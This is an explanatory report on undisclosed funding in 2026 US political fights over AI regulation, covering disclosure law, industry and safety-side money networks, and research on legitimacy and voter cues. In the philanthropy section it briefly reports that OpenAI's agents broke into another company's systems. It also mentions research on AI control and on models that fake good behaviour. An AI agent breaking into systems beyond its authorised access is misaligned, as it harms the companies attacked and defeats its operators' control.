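# Undisclosed Funding in AI Policy Fights and the Perceived Legitimacy of AI Rules

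## What is undisclosed political money, and when does a rule count as legitimate?

Undisclosed political money, often called dark money, is spending on elections or public policy whose original donors the public cannot identify. Much of it is legal in the United States, and it grew after two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend their own funds on ads for or against candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to committees that only buy such ads. By the 2026 congressional elections, companies, investors, philanthropists and advocacy groups were using these freedoms to fight over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

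The usual worry is that a rule won with secret money will look bought, and that people will neither respect nor obey it. Separating these claims requires some election law (who has to report what) and some political theory (what it means for people to accept a rule).

### Who has to report what

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law and collects the reports it requires. Whether a donor's name appears in its public records depends on the kind of organisation that took the money and on the wording, timing and medium of the ad the money paid for.

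A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with them or give to their campaigns. It must name everyone who gives it more than $200. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research office, explains in *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) that a super PAC must report $10,000 or more of spending on ads for or against candidates within 48 hours, and $1,000 or more within 24 hours when an election is close. Donors appear in its regular periodic reports, so a journalist can learn in a day that a super PAC bought an ad but wait weeks to learn who paid for it.

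A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that the tax code treats as a "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit, as Aprill explains in *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* (2019), and it may campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has never officially defined "primary", so the limit on campaigning is unclear. These groups do not have to publish their donors. In 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, they still gave the IRS a confidential list of people who had contributed $5,000 or more. The Treasury and the IRS later dropped the requirement to put donors' names and addresses on tax documents, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. For most gifts, the donor's name therefore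 does not have to be in any government file.

Whether a nonprofit must name its donors depends as much on the content of its ads as on the type of organisation. If it spends more than $250 on ads that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a candidate, it has to file a report with the FEC and name certain donors. For years the FEC asked only for people who had given money for the particular ad. A federal court threw out that reading in 2018, an appeals court agreed in 2020, and the commission removed its regulation in 2022 (FEC, *Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting*, 2022). The courts held that the statute requires significantly more disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 summary understates the duty because it mentions only gifts designated for the ads. A nonprofit that runs such ads therefore risks having to name donors who expected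 to stay anonymous.

Issue ads, which discuss a policy or a politician without words such as "vote for" or "defeat", avoid most of that risk. The Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026) reports that a nonprofit running them only has to file a yearly statement with the IRS showing how much it raised, but this omits the rules for "electioneering communications". The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines these as ads that name a federal candidate, run on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and reach at least 50,000 people in the area that votes. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a year must file a form within 24 hours.

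The FEC's *Electioneering communications* gives an invented example in which a man named Clayton Meyer gives a company $15,000 for a radio ad about healthcare that mentions a senator, less than two weeks before the election. The company has to file a report the next day with his name, his address and the amount. His name would not have to be reported if he gave the money for general purposes instead of for the ad, or if the company ran the ad in August or put it online, since the definition of an electioneering communication covers only broadcast, cable and satellite.

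### One donor, five routes

Suppose an investor wants to fund a television ad to help keep a state legislator who wrote an AI law out of Congress. Nothing becomes public when the investor writes the cheque, whichever organisation receives it. What becomes public later depends on which organisation that was.

| Route of the money | What the public can see when the ad runs | What the public can see later |
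|---|---|---|
| To a super PAC, which runs a "vote against" ad | The super PAC's name on screen; an FEC report of the spending within 24 or 48 hours | The investor's name, in the super PAC's next periodic report |
| To a 501(c)(4), which runs a "vote against" ad itself | The nonprofit's name; an FEC report of the spending | Names of the donors whom the statute covers, possibly including the investor |
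| To a 501(c)(4), which runs a television issue ad shortly before the vote | The nonprofit's name; an FEC form within 24 hours, with the investor's name only if the gift was for such ads | Yearly totals on the nonprofit's tax return |
| To a 501(c)(4), which runs the issue ad months earlier, or online | The nonprofit's name | Yearly totals on the nonprofit's tax return |
| To a 501(c)(4), which gives the money to a super PAC, which runs a "vote against" ad | The super PAC's name; an FEC report of the spending | The nonprofit's name, in the super PAC's report; the investor's name nowhere |

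The last row is the pass-through, which lets a super PAC name its donors as required while the public learns nothing useful. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), the New York Times reported after the 2026 midterms that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs could be traced only to a nonprofit formed a few weeks earlier; a watchdog group has filed a complaint. Nonprofits also transfer money to one another, and each transfer puts another name between the donor and the ad. Researchers writing on ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on economics and politics, found $3 billion in transfers from dark money groups to other 501(c) organisations in tax filings covering the 2008 to 2018 elections.

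Even direct gifts to a super PAC can stay undisclosed until after the vote, because a super PAC that starts work just before an election can miss the last pre-election reporting deadline. The nonprofit Campaign Legal Center calls these committees "pop-ups". In its *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* (2026), Saurav Ghosh and Brendan Fischer count 65 of them in the 2026 cycle, which spent about $80 million across at least 26 states. The group campaigns for stricter disclosure, but Politico's figures, cited in Goddard's *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (2026), show a similar pattern. By mid-June, super PACs that had not yet had to name their donors had spent more than $48 million on congressional primaries, over twice the total at the same stage of 2024.

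The FEC enforces these rules, but it needs four votes for any major enforcement decision, and it lost its quorum on April 30, 2025, after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others left. By October 2026 it had only two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). By December 2026 it had gone 19 months without being able to meet on possible violations, its longest such stretch in half a century, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Most committees still file their reports, but Kentucky 4th PAC, which spent nearly $6.7 million on a 2026 House primary, skipped its pre-primary report. It filed weeks after the vote, once the Campaign Legal Center had complained.

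### The two sides in AI

Two camps use these routes to fight over AI rules. The industry side wants lighter rules, or one federal standard that replaces state laws (preemption). The safety side wants stricter rules on how companies develop and deploy AI. The industry side's main super PAC, Leading the Future, names its donors, but its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for issue ads in favour of federal regulation. The safety side includes Public First, a network that backs candidates of both parties who support regulating AI.

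AI companies fund both sides. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both gave to Leading the Future. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has funded the safety side. A voter who learns only that an AI company paid for an ad therefore cannot tell which side the ad supports.

### What it means for a rule to seem legitimate

A state law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans, for example, has perceived legitimacy to the extent that people believe lawmakers made it properly and that everyone ought to obey it, including those who dislike it. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, similarly describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to see an authority as "appropriate, proper, and just" and to follow its rules voluntarily.

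This is a claim about what people believe, which philosophers distinguish from whether an authority deserves acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls these the descriptive and normative uses of the term. People's opinion of the safety-plan law could differ from its quality, for example if the law were excellent but most people thought lobbyists wrote it, or if everybody respected it though it was useless. Legitimacy differs from merit in the normative sense too. On the philosopher John Rawls's account, as the encyclopedia summarises it, institutions can be unjust and still legitimate, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice.

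Liking a rule is also different from seeing it as legitimate, so a poll showing that 70 percent of people support a law measures only its popularity. People who got what they wanted accept a rule easily, so their acceptance reveals little about its legitimacy. *Losing but Accepting*, a study of the US Supreme Court's authority, sums this up as "Legitimacy is for losers." Better evidence comes from an AI developer, or a voter worried about overregulation, who opposed the safety-plan law but accepts it anyway.

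Legitimacy also differs from trust in government, which is the expectation that officials or institutions will act honestly and competently when nobody is watching them. Somebody can distrust Congress for decades and still think that a particular statute, passed after open hearings, deserves obedience. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, treat trustworthy government as one of two conditions that produce legitimacy, along with fair procedure. They also separate the felt obligation to obey from actual compliance, a useful distinction because people comply for many reasons. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, tested legitimacy alongside partisanship, attachment to the rule of law and self-interest in a survey experiment on a national US sample.

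Most of this research concerns courts and whole governments. Applying it to a single AI statute is a stretch, though probably a reasonable one.

Political scientists also ask where legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, meaning whether officials are accountable, whether citizens can get information, and whether outside groups get a hearing. Schmidt lists transparency under throughput, but the paper is about processes inside European Union institutions, and hidden money can also damage input legitimacy. A secretly funded group that helps draft an AI bill damages throughput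 legitimacy, while a secretly funded election ad damages input legitimacy by shaping whom voters send to the legislature. Good results might make up for either kind of damage. Schmidt argues that changes in one kind of legitimacy affect the others, for better or worse.

### The chain from secrecy to a short-lived rule

The full claim is that concealment changes what voters infer about a campaign, that these inferences lower their trust in the people behind the rule, that lower trust makes the rule seem less legitimate, and that rules that seem less legitimate do not last as long. A rule lasts if it stays in force without being repealed, being overridden by a higher level of government, or losing its content. The definition includes content because a law can stay on the books without being enforced, as campaign finance law does while the commission that should enforce it cannot act.

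Every link can fail while the others hold.

Hiding who paid for an ad may not change what voters conclude from it. The sponsor's name is a cue, a simple fact that voters can use in place of detailed knowledge, and cues only work on people who look for them. Plenty of viewers never read the sponsor line. Others may guess the sponsor correctly from the message, since an ad praising a single national AI standard has an obvious likely backer. In the ProMarket study, dark money ads raised the vote for the candidates they helped. But the study compared voters who saw different ads, which leaves open whether naming the donors would have made any difference.

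Voters may change what they infer about a campaign without losing trust. A voter who already assumes that money runs politics has little trust to lose. Another may think worse of the sponsor but not of the legislators who passed the rule. A friendly-sounding group name could instead lead voters to believe that ordinary citizens were behind the campaign.

Lower trust may not make a rule seem less legitimate. If fair procedure supports legitimacy separately from trust, as Levi and colleagues propose, public hearings, recorded votes and a chance for opponents to speak could protect a law's legitimacy even when its supporters' campaign looked shady. Visible evidence that the law works might also protect it.

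Finally, a rule that people consider illegitimate can survive for a long time, because repeal takes votes and most people never think about most statutes. A rule that people respect can also be overridden. If Congress preempts state AI laws, the safety-plan law will lose its force however much the state's residents respect it. Attempts at preemption failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it.

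The effect of secrecy also shrinks at each link. If, for illustration, each link passes on 30 percent of the change it receives, less than 1 percent of the original change remains after four links. Secrecy could therefore have a substantial effect on what voters think of an ad but an undetectably small one on how long a law lasts. Secrecy can also affect a law's survival in other ways, possibly in the opposite direction. For example, donors who secretly paid to pass a rule can keep secretly paying to defend it, which would make it last longer.

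### Hidden, exposed, unnoticed

Much of the confusion about dark money comes from using "undisclosed" for three different situations. Funding is hidden when no outsider knows who the donor is, exposed when someone concealed the donor's name but it later came out, and unnoticed when the donor is on record but few people know.

The pop-up super PAC Lead Left shows how money can go from hidden to exposed or unnoticed. It registered in April 2026 and in May began running ads in Texas and Pennsylvania, spending over $3.1 million to help far-left candidates in two Democratic primaries. On June 20, after both primaries were over, it reported that all its money had come from Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican-aligned committee. The report exposed the funding to readers of campaign finance news, but a typical primary voter probably didn't notice.

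Hidden money and unnoticed money look the same to viewers while an ad is running, so they should be equally persuasive or unpersuasive. Their effects should differ if people later learn the donor's name. Finding an unnoticed donor in a public filing shows only who paid, while the exposure of a hidden donor also shows that the donor tried to keep people from finding out, which is the fact most likely to damage trust. Even after a vote, exposure can change how people regard the result.

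When researchers tell survey respondents that an ad's donors are secret and then ask how much they trust it, they draw attention to the concealment, which groups that hide their donors try to avoid. Such an experiment measures how people react when they know about the secrecy. That is closer to what happens after the secrecy is exposed than to the ordinary experience of watching an ad from a group with a pleasant name.

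## Who pays for the fights over AI rules, and how much of it is hidden?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Two networks account for most of it. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which compiles FEC filings, shows that affiliates of Leading the Future spent $36.0 million and affiliates of Public First spent $26.8 million through November 11.

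The groups say they raised far more than that. A July 2026 CNBC analysis, republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), put the two networks' own fundraising claims at more than $200 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers and a few rich individuals to super PACs and dark money groups. Outsiders can check only the donations on file at the FEC, but such totals also include money that groups merely say they have.

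Super PACs had to file another report with the FEC 30 days after the vote. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), which the pro-Trump super PAC filed on December 3, covers October 15 to November 23. Journalists and trackers compiled donor totals for the AI groups from earlier reports, so those totals leave out most gifts from the last weeks of the campaign.

### The industry side

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and gives most of its money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republican ones. It received $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker, gives the same total of $75.1 million, so the committee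 seems to have received nothing after March.

Nearly all of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and American Mission received $250,000, apparently from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

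The tracker's total for the network is $80.8 million, but this probably counts $5 million twice. Outside donations add up to only about $75.9 million, and the difference matches a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big early in 2026.

The network claimed more than $140 million in April, about $64 million more than the filings show. The difference could include money in the network's nonprofit, gifts to state committees (the super PAC sent $3 million to one in Florida), and pledges that never arrived. Brockman, for example, withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some reports wrongly attribute an earlier claim of $125 million to the filings.

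The nonprofit Build American AI holds the industry side's hidden money. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the group told Axios in August it had $50 million in the bank and would spend on ads and grassroots campaigns for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Moore links the group to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, but no public filing shows who gave what.

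The super PAC's filings limit how much of the $50 million could have come from its named donors through the super PAC. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million to Think Big and $20 million to American Mission. Subtracting those and the Florida transfer leaves about $9 million. Even if all of that went to Build American AI, at least $41 million of its money came from somewhere else. The same four donors may have given that money too.

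Build American AI also announced a super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who favour data centres. The super PAC reported no donations through September 30, started running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. Voters could not learn who its donors were before the November 3 election. If the money came from Build American AI, the post-election report will name only the nonprofit, and the industry side will also have a nonprofit through which donors can give without being named.

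Innovation Council Action's funding is harder to measure. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, leads the group, and the White House adviser David Sacks backs it. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported the plan in March. The group intended to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and then decide whom to help. It is a 501(c)(4), so its donors can stay anonymous, and the amount it raised may be very different from the $100 million it said it would spend.

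Meta, the owner of Facebook, put money into state politics through its super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which aimed to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, according to Futurism. Money in state races mostly falls under state disclosure rules, which vary, and federal trackers miss much of it. Meta's backing is public anyway, since reporting on the group identifies it with Meta.

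Some industry money goes through groups whose names make them sound like local citizens' groups. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, has set up organisations in eight states under the umbrella of America Connects, with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. Moore identifies the trade association behind them, but people who see their YouTube ads may not know who it is.

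The tech companies' traditional PACs, which give limited sums directly to campaigns, are much smaller by comparison. PaidForPolitics counts $2.4 million from all of them, including $893,000 from Google's and $62,000 from Anthropic's.

### The safety side

On the safety side, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit Public First Action funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the nonprofit.

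Public First Action announced on June 30, 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only $20 million by then (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The group had therefore raised at least $100 million by late July, with $40 million from Anthropic and about $60 million from other donors. Public First Action declines to comment on who the other donors are.

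The super PACs also take gifts directly and name those donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $4.3 million in such gifts through late June. Six Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million of that, led by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with $1 million. Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. One donor, who gave $85,000, is listed only as "Redacted".

Anthropic's corporate money apparently did not pay for the super PACs' ads, so the source of most of the ad money is unclear. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the tracker, which groups the employees' gifts under "Anthropic PBC", the company's legal name, and describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic".

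A few newer super PACs have joined the safety side. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with tech workers' money, reported $1.65 million in new donations in October. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending the same month.

### Where the $24.3 million came from

In April 2026 the AI news outlet Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action was funding its super PACs with at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name. Transformer wrote that no other AI-related 501(c)(4) was doing this at the time, and that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It also conceded that opaque AI development and opaque campaign money cause different harms. Cohen told the outlet that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

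The amount has more than quadrupled since. Koltai's figures from FEC filings, published the day before the election, give these transfers from the nonprofit:

| Recipient | From Public First Action |
|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million |
| All three | $24.3 million |

Public First PAC also sent $4.0 million to Jobs and Democracy and $0.3 million to Defending Our Values. Including those transfers in the sum could count some of the same dollars twice. The totals are consistent with what the committees spent. Jobs and Democracy received $19.4 million, with $15.4 million from the nonprofit and $4.0 million from its sister committee, and spent $18.9 million on ads and other campaigning.

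The true pass-through is probably higher. Hashim and Irwin report that in October Public First gave "another $3m" to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long supported AI safety laws. The three super PACs transferred $4.3 million to other committees, and payments between sister committees account for all of it. So the $3 million most likely came from the nonprofit, which would bring the pass-through to at least $27.3 million.

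In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift, its first, to Public First Action. The announcement was vague, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. In April, Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this restriction before.

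The April answer covered only federal elections and only the first gift, since the second didn't yet exist. In its broader July announcement, Anthropic says both donations are only for public education and policy work, and that nobody may use them to "influence the election" of candidates at any level of government. This restriction covers all $40 million that the company has announced. It does not cover gifts by Amodei and other employees, which went straight to a super PAC and were meant for elections. Anthropic's own statements are the only public evidence of the terms of its donations.

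If those statements are accurate, all $24.3 million came from other people. Public First Action had received about $60 million from others by late July, more than enough to cover that amount.

Anthropic's gifts may still have affected the election money, because an earmark controls which dollars pay for what but has less control over the total budget. Suppose Public First Action was going to spend $40 million on public education whoever paid for it. With Anthropic covering that spending, all $60 million from the other donors is free for elections. Without Anthropic, $40 million of the other donors' money goes to education and $20 million is left, which is less than the group passed to its super PACs. But if the group did the education work only because Anthropic paid for it, the gifts didn't free any money for elections. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth because they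 don't know what the group would have done without the gifts.

Anthropic's money also makes it easier for Public First Action to stay within the tax rules. According to Transformer, people usually interpret the "primary activity" limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaigning as less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent everything it raised, $24.3 million would be about 40 percent of a $60 million budget and about 24 percent of a $100 million one. Both are under half, but a cautious lawyer would much prefer 24 percent because the limit is vague.

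A third effect is on other donors. Transformer suggests that Public First looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future because people believed Anthropic was paying for campaigns, and that this may have attracted gifts from donors who could pay for them.

The earmark also leaves room for ads that come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran one that included the words "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad doesn't necessarily count as campaigning under IRS rules. The group later announced a $15 million project supporting Republican lawmakers who back AI safeguards, with more than $7 million in advertising, according to Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Whether Anthropic's terms would let its money pay for such ads depends on how strictly Anthropic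 and Public First Action read the words "influence the election".

The same reasoning applies to Build American AI. When it pays for issue ads about federal preemption or data centres, Leading the Future's donors don't have to spend that money on persuading the public and can give more to candidates.

### Donors with a name but an unclear role

The public knows who some donors are but still can't tell whom they were acting for. Brockman and his wife gave their $25 million "in a personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. That may be true in the sense that no money came from OpenAI's accounts. But Brockman co-founded the company and is its president, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. Yet OpenAI's staff pushed Brockman to withdraw the next $25 million, and some of them gave to the other side.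 Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter. A tracker that attributed every gift to the donor's employer would list OpenAI as a funder of both sides.

Amodei's $1 million raises the same problem. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the same network on the condition that none of it went to elections, but his personal gift went to elections. Legally, these are separate decisions by separate donors. But a reader who treats Brockman's money as OpenAI's should also treat Amodei's as Anthropic's, and the bar on Anthropic's money is then much less complete than the company's announcement suggests.

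Perplexity is a government contractor, so the law forbids it to spend on federal elections. Leading the Future still received $100,000 through Perplex AI, which Transformer describes as a technically separate entity. The name in the filing is accurate, and most readers would recognise it, but the gift shows that one company's money can arrive under another legal name. The money would have been much harder to trace under a less recognisable name.

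Hidden payees are a separate issue from hidden donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that the super PACs American Mission and Think Big used shell companies to conceal how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*). Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The corporations gave mail centres as their official addresses. If the allegation is correct, voters know who paid for the ads but can't find out who made them. The FEC has had too few members to rule on the complaint.

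### Philanthropy

Besides campaign money, the safety side gets funding from foundations and wealthy individuals, who support the research groups and policy organisations that write reports, advise lawmakers and train people who later work on AI rules. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

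Coefficient publishes a database with the recipient, amount and purpose of its grants. Anyone can look up the grant in that headline, which gave $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, for work on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to misbehave) and on models that fake good behaviour. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so people who wonder whether the investigators were independent can at least see who pays them.

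The database lists about 226 AI safety grants for 2025, totaling around $400 million. That is more than six times what the two super PAC networks spent on candidates, but the comparison is rough because most of the grants pay for research unrelated to elections.

The database doesn't list every grant, and Coefficient does not publish a total for the unlisted ones. Grant records also don't show how recipients spend their general funds or what funders give personally. If a donor to Coefficient also gave to Public First Action, the gift would not be a Coefficient grant, and Public First Action would not have to report the donor's name. The grant records therefore can't show whether anyone has made such a gift.

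Among other funders, Longview Philanthropy mostly advises private donors on where to give, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes grants that come mainly from one known donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Industry money is entering philanthropy too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, some of it on AI safety. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned, their founders and employees will have far more to give away. Some of them already give to super PACs.

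### Which side hides more

The table shows each group's money and whether the public can see where it came from. The groups reported the figures for plans and bank balances.

| Group | Side | Total | Are the donors named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission | Industry | $75.9 million received | By law |
| Building the Future | Industry | $2.5 million spent | By law, but only after the vote |
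| Build American AI | Industry | $50 million in the bank | Hidden |
| Innovation Council Action | Industry | $100 million planned | Hidden |
| American Technology Excellence Project (Meta) | Industry | $65 million planned | By law |
| Public First Action, gifts from Anthropic | Safety | $40 million | By choice |
| Public First Action, all other gifts | Safety | About $60 million, of which $24.3 million went to super PACs | Hidden |
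| Public First's three super PACs, direct gifts | Safety | About $4.3 million through June | By law |
| Guardrails Alliance | Safety | $1.65 million in new donations in October | By law |
| Tomorrow Together | Safety | $4 million in announced spending | By law |
| Coefficient Giving | Safety (mostly research) | About $400 million in listed grants for 2025 | By choice, with some grants unlisted |

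The safety side hides much more of the money that pays for "vote for" and "vote against" ads than the industry side does. Its three main super PACs took $24.3 million from unnamed donors and about $4.3 million from named ones, so roughly 85 percent of their money is hidden. Named gifts after June would lower that figure somewhat. The only comparable money on the industry side is the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent, about 3 percent of what the network's super PACs received. This comparison rests mostly on FEC filings, and only a large surprise in the post-election reports would reverse it.

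Counting the nonprofits' other money narrows the gap between the two sides. Public First Action's unnamed donors gave between $56 million and $60 million, depending on whether its announced total includes the direct gifts to its super PACs. That is a little under 60 percent of the money its network raised. Build American AI holds between $41 million and $50 million from unnamed donors, which is 35 to 40 percent of its network's money. The safety side still hides more, both in dollars and as a share of its total, if Innovation Council Action is left out.

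Including it could reverse the result. If Innovation Council Action has raised more than about $20 million, the industry side has the larger hidden sum. If it has raised more than about $60 million, the industry side also has the larger hidden share, unless the total includes Meta's $65 million, which would lower that share. Nobody outside the group knows whether it has raised more than either amount.

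The nonprofits' own claims about their fundraising are also unreliable. Public First Action and Build American AI both benefit from looking rich, since apparent wealth helps the first reassure its allies that it can protect them and helps the second frighten its opponents. Early in 2026, Carson said his group had raised nearly $50 million, but a spokesperson later didn't answer when Transformer asked whether he meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. Tax returns for 2026, due in 2027, should show how much each nonprofit took in and which organisations it gave money to, but they won't include donors' names.

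## What can voters work out when the sponsor is hidden?

Voters who cannot see who paid for an ad still have its content, the name at the end, and some idea of who usually pays for ads like it. Much of the theory about what voters can work out from these clues comes from ballot measures, where they decide on a law directly and without party labels.

### Knowing only where the insurers stood

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Insurers were behind three of them, and trial lawyers sponsored a fourth in response, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group from the opposing camp. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed the fifth, Proposition 103. One of the insurers' measures, Proposition 104, included a clause that would have canceled Proposition 103. Voters had trouble keeping track of the measures. In an October survey described in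 the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, roughly four in ten people had not heard enough about Proposition 103 to form an impression of it.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to sort these voters by how much they knew about the measures' content and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. On all five measures, badly informed voters who knew the insurers' position voted within about 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters who also knew it. Badly informed voters who didn't know it differed from that same group by 8 to 49 points, with the widest gap on Proposition 103. Lupia's knowledge scale gave people credit for some answers they left blank, so some of the voters he classed as well-informed probably weren't. Stricter scoring widens the first gap to between 3 and 8 points, but the pattern remains.

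The insurers tried to hide their role by sending money through groups that looked pro-consumer, yet many voters still knew which side the insurers were on, probably because the fight was so prominent. The campaigns spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurers' side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Every voter could also read in the official ballot pamphlet that Proposition 104 would cancel Proposition 103. Proposition 103, Nader's measure, won, and the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* noted that it was the one voters least associated with narrow interests. The 1988 vote is therefore good evidence that a simple cue can replace detailed knowledge, but weak evidence about what happens when concealment works. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy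 strategies and outcomes*, addressed that case theoretically, showing that rational voters without credible cues can vote for the outcome they like least, which gives well-funded interests room to manipulate the result.

The 1988 finding has two limits. Voters were not randomly assigned to know the insurers' position, and those who knew it may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about insurance. People can also vote as well-informed voters do without voting for what they want.

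Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tested the second point with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. Proposition 7 would have required California's utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025, and the utilities opposed it. Interviewers first asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even at higher prices. Several minutes later they asked how people had voted, and whether they knew basic facts about the measure and the utilities' position. Like Lupia, the researchers found that people who knew the utilities' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But neither group voted in line with its stated preference more often than people who knew neither. About a quarter of voters went against their preference, mostly people who favoured renewable energy and voted no.

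That result probably doesn't hold generally. If it did, hiding a sponsor would do voters very little harm, because the sponsor's name wouldn't have helped them. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that someone can want renewable energy and still think a particular measure is badly written, in which case a no vote is not a mistake. California also prints a short summary of each measure on the ballot, so even voters who knew nothing beforehand had some information. A viewer of an ad about a congressional candidate gets no such summary.

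In 1988, voters needed to know little more than that insurers opposed a measure. Learning that an AI company paid for a campaign helps voters much less, because AI companies fund both sides.

### When is it reasonable to believe a stranger?

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later turned the argument about cues into a formal model, which Lupia's slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) set out. In the model, a speaker tells a listener that some option is better or worse than the alternative, and is free to lie. The listener is unsure whether the option is better, whether the speaker wants the same outcome as the listener, and whether the speaker knows anything useful.

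In the only equilibrium where the listener learns anything, the listener believes the speaker, and a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if they share the listener's interests and lies if their interests are opposed. Lupia and McCubbins prove that this equilibrium exists only if the listener thinks the speaker is more likely than not to share their interests and has some chance of being knowledgeable.

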